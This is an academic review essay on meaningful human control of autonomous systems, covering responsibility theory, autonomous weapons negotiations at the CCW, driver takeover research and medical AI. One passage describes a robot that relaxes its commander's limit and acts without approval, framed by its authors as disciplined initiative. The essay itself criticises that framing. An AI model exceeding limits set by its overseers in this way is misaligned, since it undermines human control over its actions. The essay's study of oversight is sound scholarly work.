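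Veluwenkamp sees three ways to resolve the problem. Proponents could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would rule out a widely held group of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are mental states, but would then need a new argument for why tracking has anything to do with responsibility. The third option, which he prefers, is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible and keep tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves. After the crash at the school, investigators would ask who understood how the car chose its speed and was aware of being responsible for it, not whose reasons the car had been following.

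### Can roles make a reason somebody's own?

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to defend the link between tracking and responsibility. In their example, an AI agent manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It declines meetings on her behalf, and each refusal is sensible because the slot is full or the topic is minor. But over a week, most refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The agent has responded well to the close reasons but missed a distant one, her commitment to mentoring.

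She has that commitment because she supervises these students, and a journalist who writes to her doesn't share it. Baum and colleagues argue that roles tie reasons to people in this way even when the underlying reason is neutral. Perhaps everyone has some reason to protect unpublished research, but the rule is in the agent's instructions because her institution imposes it. So when the agent responds to the rule, it responds to her reasons, and tracking gives a basis for attributing responsibility to her. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

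The reply works for the professor because the agent acts for one person. It works less well for the speeding car, because the manufacturer, the traffic authority and perhaps the passenger all have roles that give them a reason to want the car to slow down near children, so roles still leave several candidates. Baum and colleagues also base responsibility on more than tracking. They hold that the professor must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That opportunity is a fact about her position, the kind of fact tracing examines.

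### Reasons that do not settle the matter

Kozlovski replied to both sides in 2025 in *Ethics and Information Technology*. He considers the framework promising but thinks it needs further theoretical and practical refinement.

Kozlovski challenges Veluwenkamp with the example of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The addict has strong normative reasons not to go, so a car that tracked only normative reasons would apparently have to refuse. Kozlovski doubts that it should. Yet it seems right for a car to refuse a passenger who wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. One remedy is to specify in advance which moral considerations the car may take into account, and to exclude those about the passenger's choice of destination. Veluwenkamp could also reply that an adult's right to choose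 where to go is itself a normative reason. The car would then have to weigh that right against the loss of the college fund, and Kozlovski thinks the whole debate has neglected this kind of weighing.

Kozlovski calls the problem *reasons underdetermination*. Sometimes the reasons for two options don't make either one better, but don't make them equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. More information or computing power would not help, because there is no best answer to find. Kozlovski's example is an officer deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers. An engineer could assign numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the ideal punishment, but the result would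 be absurd.

He makes the same criticism of the proximity scale, arguing that it needs a unit for measuring reasons against one another. This is only partly fair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and reasons can be ordered without a unit. But an order cannot help when the conflicting reasons are at the same level, as when two patients need the same organ.

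The organ case is also a problem for those who would rather rely on tracing. Suppose software recommends patient A, and the doctor has to answer for the decision. If the software reports that A is younger, she can explain what counted in A's favour, but not why A came before B, who may have small children or a better chance of recovery. Kozlovski grants that such a report may be enough for blame, which mainly requires establishing that the decision did not rest on bad reasons. It is not enough for a doctor who must justify the choice, or for one whose choice is supposed to express her own values. Relying on tracing instead of tracking therefore does not remove the need for reasons, because a person often needs access to them to answer for a decision.

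Software could decline to make a recommendation in such cases, but it might be of little use if they are common. Another possibility comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. This suits the demand for human control, since the doctor would be making the choice rather than just passing it on. Kozlovski leaves it to future research to show how either idea could work in practice.

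### Safety without blame

Even if Veluwenkamp is right that tracing should settle responsibility, his later work with Frank Hindriks suggests that tracking is still needed. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm, because it was an accident, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who set the machine up. They argue that people should worry instead about whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

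Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a *control gap* as a mismatch between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should possess or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A self-driving car passing a school has causal control over whether a child lives, and if nothing in or around the car responds to the presence of children, there is a control gap. They argue for a duty to close such gaps. Meaningful human control is one way to do so, and the others are safety engineering, social control, and machines that are themselves moral agents.

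On this view, whether a system responds to reasons matters before anything has gone wrong and regardless of who would take the blame. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a similar distinction and proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower concepts, one for epistemic problems about responsibility and one for misaligned control.

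Tracking requires a system to respond to all the relevant reasons, including reasons to take some risk, so it demands more than safety. A car that never exceeded walking pace would rarely hurt anyone, but it would not go faster for a passenger who was bleeding to death, and it would ignore nearly everything else people want from a car. Tracing is no substitute for tracking, because pedestrians are in as much danger as before when a manufacturer knows what its cars miss and accepts the blame.

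### Two kinds of test

If control requires tracking, measuring it requires a test of what the system does when the reasons change, as with the delivery robot and the ambulance. *CARE-Drive* (2026) applies such a test to driving decisions made by vision language models, which process images and text together. It assesses whether the decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on models whose inner workings nobody can read.

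What a tester should change depends on whether the system is meant to track motivating or normative reasons. The tester can check whether the speeding car tracks motivating reasons by changing what the passenger wants while keeping the road the same, and whether it tracks normative reasons by putting children at the kerb while keeping the passenger's wishes the same. A car that always did as the passenger asked would pass the first test and fail the second. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) is close to the motivating reading, on which a car tracks its driver's reason if it changes lanes in a way the driver considers smooth. Drivers are good judges of what they want but less reliable on what they ought to want, so a test of normative reasons requires someone else to decide beforehand which facts should count. If Kozlovski is right,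 some situations will also have several acceptable responses, and the tester will be able to mark a response as clearly wrong but not as best.

No result of this kind would satisfy someone who thinks that responsibility depends on tracing. That person needs to test what people understand about the system, whether they can do anything about it, and whether they recognise that they are responsible for it. Asking them whether they trust the system would not be enough. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* that users often cannot independently check the output they base their decisions on. They propose giving users *defeaters*, which are either warnings that the system is unreliable in a particular case or separate evidence that its output is wrong. A tester could do the same with a remote supervisor of the speeding car, by telling her that low sun is blinding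 its camera, or by showing her roadside footage of children in the road while the car reports that the road is clear. A supervisor who understands the car should stop relying on it in both cases, but if she has no way to slow it down, she still lacks the ability to act that tracing also requires.

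## What counts as control over a weapon?

People may want control of an autonomous weapon so that they can stop it from hitting the wrong target, so that someone answers for what it does, or because they believe a machine should never decide who dies. These reasons call for different kinds of control. If mistakes were the only worry, a weapon that made none would need no supervisor, but someone who thinks killing must be a human decision would still object to it.

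Amoroso and Tamburrini, who work on international law and the philosophy of technology, turn these purposes into three roles that people must always fill. They think the degree of control needed to fill these roles depends on the weapon and how it is used.

### Three roles for the human

A *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing them excessive harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, since machines feel no fear or anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine that did better on average could still do worse in some cases. Researchers have caused image classifiers to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which are mistakes no soldier would make. A person could therefore still catch errors that the machine would miss.

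To show that someone fills this role, a tester would need evidence that this person stops wrong attacks in time. In an exercise, the tester could have the weapon sometimes target a school bus, without warning the operator, and record how many of these attacks the operator aborts. The exercise should also include lawful attacks, to check that the operator can tell the difference. A clean record in the field would be weaker evidence, because the weapon may not have made any mistakes to catch.

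An *accountability attractor* is someone whom a court could justly hold responsible if the weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Criminal responsibility requires intent or knowledge, but a commander might truthfully plead that nobody could have foreseen a bizarre error in the weapon's perception, and the engineers might truthfully plead that they could not test it for every battlefield. Some people propose that the state should pay for all the damage, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation does not condemn the act as a crime, as punishment does.

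The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks commanders can avoid the problem. In her view, they should deploy such a weapon only where they can tell that the harm it does would be permissible, and take the blame if they deploy it anywhere else. Johannes Himmelreich defines this control more exactly. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur in those situations without the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander must then be confident that the real battlefield resembles the planned one. In a crowded fight with fast machines on both sides, that confidence is often unjustified.

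Evidence for this role concerns what the commander knew when giving the order. Useful records would include the test results the commander had seen, the known failures, the intelligence about civilians nearby and the limits set on the attack. A signature shows only that there is someone to blame. A stricter check would be to simulate an unlawful strike, give the records to military prosecutors, and ask whether they could prove that anyone had intent or knowledge. This check would not show whether anyone could have stopped the weapon.

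A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers. The argument comes partly from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that even in war people must acknowledge those they kill as persons. When a machine selects the target, nobody decides whether that person should live. Burri disagrees, and compares the weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this comparison reduces a decision about someone's life to a check that the target is legitimate, whereas a soldier can conclude that an enemy is a lawful target and still let him go.

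This role is the hardest to find evidence for because the weapon's accuracy is irrelevant to it. The evidence would have to show that a person formed an intention about the particular target, with enough time and information to decide otherwise. Logs could show how long the operator looked and whether the operator ever declined a lawful attack, and an interviewer could ask for the reasons behind a particular strike. This evidence would not prove that anyone weighed the decision to take a life, though approving hundreds of targets at two seconds each would be good evidence that nobody did.

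### How much control, for which weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for all weapons. They adapt a five-step scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and explain when each step would be acceptable.

| Division of work | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default, for any weapon |
| A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default, for any weapon |
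| A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack | If states agree on an exception, for instance for targets that planners chose in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort | If states agree on an exception, and only for defence against objects |
| A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after launch | Never, unless the limits of time and space are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target |

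Each exception would be an if-then rule, with conditions about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are predictable enough, a supervisor with a veto is sufficient. The ability to search for a long time, to learn, or to act in a swarm counts in favour of stricter control.

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, fits the exception. It does not target people, so the supervisor's main task is to stop it from firing at the wrong thing. Israel's Harpy NG also targets objects, but it can fly over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. The commander's information from launch may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes, because the enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital.

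Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a fine distinction between two uses of guided missiles. In the first, an operator fires a salvo at a line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the choice of targets to the operator, even though each missile selects its own tank. They reach the opposite conclusion about one mode of Britain's Brimstone missile, which searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, but the missile determines which objects to hit. They acknowledge that this case is borderline. They add that the Royal Air Force could not use an earlier, purely autonomous Brimstone under its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

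Amoroso and Tamburrini note, in discussing faster offensive weapons, that supervision at superhuman speed may leave only an illusion of control. The same problem weakens the exception for defensive systems. A supervisor has little time to veto a system that must intercept a rocket within seconds, so much of the system's safety has to come from limits on what it may shoot at. A critic can ask why such limits, if they are good enough for defensive systems, are not good enough for other weapons.

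### Before the attack or during it?

Campaigners have argued that humans "should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations", as Human Rights Watch put it in 2016. The case for this is that the situation can change after launch. For example, a soldier may surrender, or a family may drive into the area.

Wood calls such requirements "bans in disguise", because an autonomous weapon is by definition one that can attack without a person's involvement at the time. The requirements would also rule out missile defences that nobody has opposed, and perhaps any shell that scatters several warheads, since each warhead could count as a separate attack. The charge of disguise is only partly fair, because these groups have also called openly for a ban, as Wood acknowledges. The charge matters more for a government that endorses meaningful human control believing it is agreeing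 to a restriction rather than a ban.

Wood relies on limits and on a person's decision to deploy the weapon, rather than on live oversight. Users can restrict where and when the weapon operates. They can also limit the damage it can do by choosing its hardware, since a weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a large building. They can have it switch itself off after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop', in which people set the rules, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that control requires people only in the policy loop, provided that they understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. The argument does not cover weapons that keep learning in the field.

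If a soldier sends such a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, the weapon extends the soldier's will. Wood contrasts this with software that recommends targets and leaves every final decision to a person. People tend to defer to the recommendations, and when they do, they may hand their will over to the machine. Someone who approves each strike could therefore have less control than someone who launched an autonomous weapon an hour earlier. This is a good argument against treating live approval as sufficient, but it does not show that live oversight is unnecessary, because a supervisor who pays attention can still react to the family in the car.

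Wood also sets a low bar for control. On this account, a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. That standard makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't protect people from being hit. Limits set in advance protect people only from the dangers that someone foresaw. The soldier in Wood's example has decided that the crews of any tanks in the square may die, without deciding about any particular crew. Whether that is enough moral agency depends on whether a person can respect someone's humanity while choosing only a category, which Wood's theory of control does not resolve.

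Wood also criticizes the tracking condition. A thermostat remains under its owner's control even if it cools the office when the owner has a moral reason to keep it warm, such as a visit from a sick colleague. International law also doesn't require a weapon to respond to moral reasons. A defender of tracking could accept both points about the device alone, because the condition also covers its users and surroundings. For example, an order that keeps an anti-tank weapon away from farmland may be part of how the whole system responds to the moral reasons for protecting farmers.

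The Dutch government has taken a position close to Wood's, under which commanders can exercise meaningful control while they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for targets that planners know about in advance. It fails for targets that turn up later, because a state that owes civilians a duty of care could not influence events after launch.

The two sides are closer than the phrase "bans in disguise" suggests. Wood says that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and impact, and that responsible use requires narrow limits on both. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept an unsupervised attack if the limits were tight enough. Neither side gives a number for these limits. Researchers could help by measuring how often civilians enter an area of a given size within ten minutes, an hour or nine hours after a person last looked at it. The results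 would be less useful for weapons that target people, because a soldier can surrender in a second.

### The operator who ran out of time

Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lena Trabucco imagines a drone strike in which a person oversees the attack as it happens but does not change the outcome. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants.

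Trabucco objects to looking only at the operator, because developers and planners had already shaped the outcome. The campaign planner had authorised strikes in remote places, and the drone may have followed that rule exactly, since the vehicle had not yet reached the houses. Screen design can also influence the operator, who may respond differently to "95 per cent likely to be hostile" than to "5 per cent likely not to be hostile".

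For the same reason, Trabucco objects to all three of Article 36's original requirements. Trabucco argues that the laws of war already oblige planners to gather information about a target, that human approval of every attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes after the attack and so does not affect what the weapon does. The last objection is doubtful, because a commander who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to ask harder questions before ordering it.

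A more serious difficulty is that Trabucco does not claim that control at any one stage is enough, or that control at all the stages together is. Investigators would know where to look, but not what would count as adequate control. This could also make it easier to evade responsibility, since each of the many people involved can point to the others. The operator in the example still matters. Somebody built or configured the drone so that it could fire without an answer. If it had been set to hold fire until the operator approved, the operator's hesitation would have saved six people.

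### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and three colleagues object to the word "control" because they think it conflicts with autonomy, in human teams as well as in machines. Many Western armies follow *mission command*, in which a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines in the same way. Constant oversight slows decisions and needs a radio link that an enemy can disrupt.

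In one worked example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the robot must report back with a recommendation. The robot slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The robot tries to report this, but the message fails to get through and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

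Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as an example of disciplined initiative. But this is a rescue, and the commander could accept a few lost minutes afterwards. If a weapon exceeded its limits and attacked something, later approval would not help the people it had hit. The example also shows how command differs from Wood's policy loop. Wood's weapon stays within the limits people have set, whereas the robot relaxes a limit because it calculates that the commander's broader purpose requires it.

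Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust between soldiers does not carry over to machines, and they replace it with the commander's confidence in a tested system. The robot still needs some working grasp of what the commander wants, but they acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding. They argue that autonomous weapons create no gap in accountability because a chain of human decisions always leads to deployment. But such a chain does not guarantee that anyone in it had the intent or knowledge a criminal court would look for.

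Their proposal would even let a machine divide its mission and delegate parts to other machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaigning coalition, told delegates at UN talks in March that chains of command and control "will and must always be human".

### What states have agreed on

Those talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The older phrase is still used elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, used it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement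 that urged states to preserve such control. Human Rights Watch told the experts in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that it cared more about the substance than the term.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft dated 18 December, gives the new phrase some content. It calls on states to:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
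- ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention;
- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, and/or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

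None of these measures requires a person to approve or watch an individual attack. Because the fourth uses "and/or", even a weapon that nobody can recall could comply with it. The draft is therefore closer to Wood than to the campaigners on timing. It serves the fail-safe and accountability roles fairly well, but it offers little beyond a call for "due regard for ethical considerations" to someone who thinks a person must decide on each death. An armed version of Hepworth's robot could violate the third measure by relaxing its own limits.

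The chair also moved the clause on human judgement and control from a part of the text about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The change bears on a legal question that Trabucco also raises. The laws of war require people to use every weapon in compliance with the law, but they do not explicitly require human control.

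Human Rights Watch objected that the December draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July 2026, a draft report again included requirements of this kind, which the ICRC welcomed in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But the July draft no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted this limit restored because other targets can change their status. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

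The ICRC's own position is stricter than the drafts. It calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people (ICRC, 2026). For all others, it calls for limits on targets, time, area and situation, and for effective human supervision with the chance to intervene. Its representative stressed that it does not seek to prohibit every autonomous weapon (Al-Monitor, 2026). Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer the opposite default, under which close human control applies to every weapon that states have not expressly exempted.

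US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Wood quotes it, the directive requires that trained operators be able to understand a weapon readily, see its status and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. "Judgment" is a looser word than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment before launch without being able to intervene afterwards.

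Some of the disagreement is over law rather than what control means. Amoroso and Tamburrini looked at an earlier version of the US directive, which allowed unsupervised targeting only with non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, and supervised autonomy for defence so long as the weapon did not select people. They thought these limits would achieve much of what they want if used as a legal standard for reviewing weapons, but objected that senior US officials could override them. A treaty with the same limits would remove that objection, but a treaty would not by itself resolve Human Rights Watch's complaint that the drafts ask states to ensure human control without prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it.

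Many states support the drafts. In a joint paper, CCW (2025), a group of states noted growing agreement on context-appropriate human judgement and control, and considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough.

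A UN transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. The experts could agree partly because the report contains elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so a state could accept the wording on human control and still refuse to be bound by it.

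The decision on whether to negotiate a binding treaty fell to the convention's review conference in November. In August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called the conference the clearest path for states to make that decision, and the ICRC wanted it to authorise negotiations in 2027. With or without a treaty, someone will still have to work out how long a weapon may search and over how large an area, because the December draft calls for limits on both but doesn't specify them.

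## What counts as control in driving, medicine and public decisions?

Time limits human control on the road as well as in war. Researchers have measured how long drivers need to take over from an automated car, and they often need longer than the situation allows. Doctors and officials usually have more time, but it is less clear who is making the decision.

### The driver who has to supervise

SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the levels of automation that most of the car industry uses. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions and the driver may do something else, but must take over when the car alerts them to. At both levels, the driver is supposed to have control over the car's movement in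 the next few seconds, mainly to avoid a crash.

A Level 2 driver usually also has to answer for a crash. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers "remain legally responsible while being less active in control". Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, report that Tesla's customers must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car at all times before they can switch on Autopilot. Yet the automation takes away the activity that keeps a driver attentive. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, cite psychological research in which people who only monitored a system noticed less and reacted more slowly. They argue that this is how human attention works, so drivers can't be expected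 to overcome it by trying harder.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to take over from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the research literature, where the means of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It was 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. Both averages are based on data published in 2019. Liang and colleagues take the difference as a warning that times from driving simulators may not apply to real cars.

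At 100 km/h, a car covers about 75 metres in 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than the average, so a car that allowed only the average time would not give many of them enough.

Drivers can also make a first input before they understand the situation, which took them 8 to 15 seconds in the research that Robbins cites. A driver might brake within three seconds without knowing that a lorry is close behind. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, and with moderately higher crash rates. It also found that urgent requests were associated with takeover times 36.7 per cent longer, whereas Liang and colleagues report in their review that urgency generally makes drivers respond faster.

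Designers of Level 3 cars have to decide how early the car should ask the driver to take over. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds, although in one of them drivers still had poor awareness of the situation after that time. The studies in the review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. More time helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. From the studies that gave enough detail, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. With these averages, a car travelling at 100 km/h would have to detect the need for a takeover about 240 metres in advance.

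A Level 2 car may give the driver no warning to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes *silent failures*, in which the car's model of the road or its planned action does not match the actual hazard, so it gives no alert. The driver then has to notice the hazard, realise that the car has not detected it, and act.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. Among takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6 per cent began before the system disengaged. But the danger often grew after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision (how long the car would take to hit that vehicle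 if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after they took over. The data include only cases in which someone took over, so we cannot tell from them how often drivers missed a hazard completely.

One response is to move responsibility away from the driver. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself, and a company is answerable instead. This does not help drivers whose cars need constant supervision, and it changes who takes the blame without giving anyone more time to brake. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a workshop where 11 invited experts warned that naming a liable party may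 leave the underlying problem in place. They wanted regular checks of drivers' skills and better backup systems for when a driver fails to respond.

### What crash records and drivers reveal

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have twice used tracking and tracing to evaluate cars on public roads, once from crash records and once from interviews.

Calvert and colleagues analysed three crashes. The first was the Tesla's fatal collision with a lorry in 2016. In the second, in Arizona in March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian. In the third, two months later, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries. They used official reports on the first two crashes and, because investigators had not yet reported on the third, police statements in the press. They asked who was operating each car, and then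 whether the car and driver together satisfied the two conditions.

The automation was operating all three cars. None braked adequately or swerved, as people would have wanted them to, so Calvert and colleagues conclude that tracking failed. Tracing failed because no one met all its requirements. The drivers could be expected to know that they might be blamed, but not to monitor the car as well as the role demanded. The manufacturers knew the limits of their systems and published them, but Calvert and colleagues think the manufacturers used disclaimers to avoid seeing themselves as responsible. The delivery robot's engineers and supervisor were in much the same position.

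The Uber crash is the most informative of the three. The car's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision but did not determine that the car needed to brake until 1.3 seconds before impact. The driver was distracted, but the design also mattered. Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert her. Six seconds is more than twice the average takeover time in the research literature, so an alert at the first detection might have given many drivers enough time, while an alert at 1.3 seconds would have been too late for most.

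Calvert and colleagues extend their conclusion to all cars at Levels 1 to 3, but three crashes are not enough evidence for that. They chose cases in which the driver had failed to intervene in time, then used this failure as part of their evidence that drivers lack the capacity to intervene. Wang and Zhou's data contain thousands of cases in which drivers did intervene. The Uber car was also a prototype. Calvert and colleagues themselves point out that a crash does not prove a loss of control, because someone driving by hand might have crashed too.

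Suryana and colleagues worked from 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or its Full Self-Driving Beta, which could also make turns and navigate around obstacles. They left out four interviews in German. The interviews came from an earlier project and lasted 78 minutes on average, and nobody had introduced the drivers to the idea of meaningful human control.

To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They coded whether the feature had behaved as Tesla says it should, and whether the driver trusted it and felt safe. More than 80 per cent of the mentions of lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Reports of automatic braking and collision warnings were mixed. One driver said the car braked when a vehicle the driver had not seen stopped suddenly. Others said their car braked for no reason,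 or would have run over a piece of wood at highway speed. Sometimes a feature worked as specified but the driver still disliked it, as when a car gave a warning and braked hard for a vehicle 200 metres away. The researchers counted such cases as partial tracking, because the car met the manufacturer's expectations but not the driver's.

The coding comes close to measuring whether drivers approve of their cars. In the terms of Veluwenkamp's objection, it captures motivating reasons better than normative ones. It also leaves out pedestrians and other road users.

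Suryana and colleagues took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions. Drivers should know that they must stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, should be able to correct the car, and should accept responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned driving with one. Nineteen said they accepted responsibility, including one who expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Another driver rested his hands under the wheel on the highway and jiggled it whenever the car prompted him.

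Several drivers said they were less alert with Autopilot than with the Beta system, in some cases because they trusted Autopilot more. This is a problem for any theory that requires both tracking and tracing, because a car that responds better to what its driver wants may improve tracking but worsen tracing by leaving the driver less prepared to correct it.

Suryana and colleagues consider that drivers who know they must stay alert formally meet that part of the tracing condition, even if they don't always do it. This is generous, because someone can know Tesla's rule without knowing that the car may miss a piece of wood. The interviewees also came mainly from online groups for Tesla owners, which probably attract enthusiasts, and a driver who says she is ready to brake might still brake too late. The two evaluations are likely to err in opposite directions, since the crash records leave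 out drivers who coped and the interviews leave out most of those who didn't.

### The patient's claim

In medicine, the doctor is the obvious person to control an AI system. Liu and Xu hold that if a doctor disputes a system's diagnosis, the doctor must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. This makes sense for a question such as whether a mole is malignant, which the doctor is better placed to answer than the patient. Outside emergencies and surgery, there are usually days or weeks to get a second opinion.

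Choosing a treatment is different because it depends on what the patient wants. The UK Supreme Court dealt with this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), which did not involve AI. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, partly because she believed most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Knowing more about the risk did not entitle the doctor to decide how much it mattered.

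Rosalind McDougall applied a similar idea to AI in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. Any ranking assumes a goal for treatment, such as keeping the patient alive as long as possible, but a patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. McDougall argues that if the system's goal is fixed and nobody mentions it, medicine could return to doctors deciding for their patients. She wants "value-flexible" systems that take account of each patient's goals and prompt doctor and patient to discuss them.

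Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. A doctor and patient can discuss a treatment ranking and still choose something else. Di Nucci added that machine learning might make care more personal by identifying what works for particular kinds of patients.

Di Nucci is right that the patient can still refuse. But a patient who sees only a list ranked by survival may not realise that a different goal would have produced a different list, and a busy doctor may not either. A researcher could test McDougall's proposal by entering the same clinical record twice, once for a patient who wants to live as long as possible and once for a patient who wants to avoid pain, and checking whether the ranking changes. If it does not, the system does not respond to one of the patient's own reasons.

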